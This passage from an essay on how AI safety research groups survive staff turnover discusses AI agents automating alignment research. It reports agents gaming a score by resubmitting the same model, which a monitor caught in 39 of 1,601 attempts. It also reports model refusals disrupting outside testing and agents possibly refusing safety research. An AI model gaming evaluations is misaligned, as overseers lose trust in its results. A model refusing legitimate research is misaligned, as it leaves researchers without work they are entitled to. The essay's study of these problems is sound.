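The Long-Term Future Fund could not easily outlast its staff. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, its identity was so closely tied to the people running it that EA Funds closed it and started a separate fund with a new team. Shared leadership makes such a closure less likely, because at least two people know the funders, the plans and the reasons for past decisions, but it takes more senior time and can slow decisions. Resolution, which brought together senior people from two organisations, could probably carry on if one of them left.

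Written records are a cheaper way to limit the damage from staff turnover. A page on why each abandoned idea failed could save a successor weeks. Open code and data help even if the whole team leaves, as EleutherAI found when it built on OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment. AI companies can't share code and data as freely when the research involves unreleased models.

Some knowledge only passes between people who work together. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, a three-month overlap with a successor costs about $75,000. Few groups can arrange this after an ordinary resignation, because notice periods are often shorter than hiring takes. An overlap is easier to arrange when leaders announce their plans early or agree to keep advising, as Geoffrey Irving did at UK AISI.

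Competitive pay reduces departures. Barnes says fundraising limits METR's recruitment to some degree, particularly as AI companies' pay offers soar. But higher pay uses up reserves faster. If the group in the runway example had 20 staff and paid each of them another $50,000 a year, its $4.5 million would last just under ten months instead of twelve.

### What AI agents change

AI agents can now do some alignment research, which could make groups less vulnerable to resignations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known problems in small open models. These problems included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested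 each one in about half an hour on a single chip and shared the results.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

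The contest wasn't quite even. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the difference in cost is enormous. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. A single researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for one eight-hour day. (The $960 leaves out the chips used for training and the people who built the tests.)

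The agents also rely on good records more than most human teams do. Each agent starts every round of work with only a written memory of what it has tried, so it loses anything it doesn't write down. It must describe its method in a short paper before testing it, and an automated reviewer rejects papers that omit a detail needed to repeat the work. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, the agents closed 17% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy instead of 23%. This was a single run, so it is only weak evidence.

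Work organised like this could survive a funding gap better than a human team's work could, because a group could restart its agents from their notes and code. The group would need the same AI model at a similar price, or a newer one that worked at least as well.

Outside groups that use agents therefore depend somewhat less on staff, but more on compute and on the companies that sell the models. These companies can raise prices, retire models or restrict what the models will do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards have already interfered with outside testing. Claude Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted its refusals as wrong answers. Agents could also refuse to help researchers who study dangerous behaviour.

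Access matters even more for research on the newest models. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it brought that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This experiment required access to Anthropic's unreleased models. An outside group could use agents based on models that anyone can download, which no company can take away, but it would probably get weaker results.

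People are also still better than AI models at choosing what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did little better than guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. A reader on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

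Agreement in the researchers' judgements rose from 53% to 68% after they had each talked with a partner and set aside the choices they felt unsure about. This was before Baig and colleagues narrowed the test to pairs with a large difference in score. Experienced colleagues who can argue with each other therefore seem worth keeping together, even if agents run most of the experiments.

Checking the results needs people too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving a company wrongly confident that its next model is safe. Irving and Pfau, who both worked on that paper, are now at Resolution, which plans to rely heavily on automation.

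Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing problems that existing tests could measure. Their monitor still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Reading all 1,601 short papers at fifteen minutes each would take one person about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.
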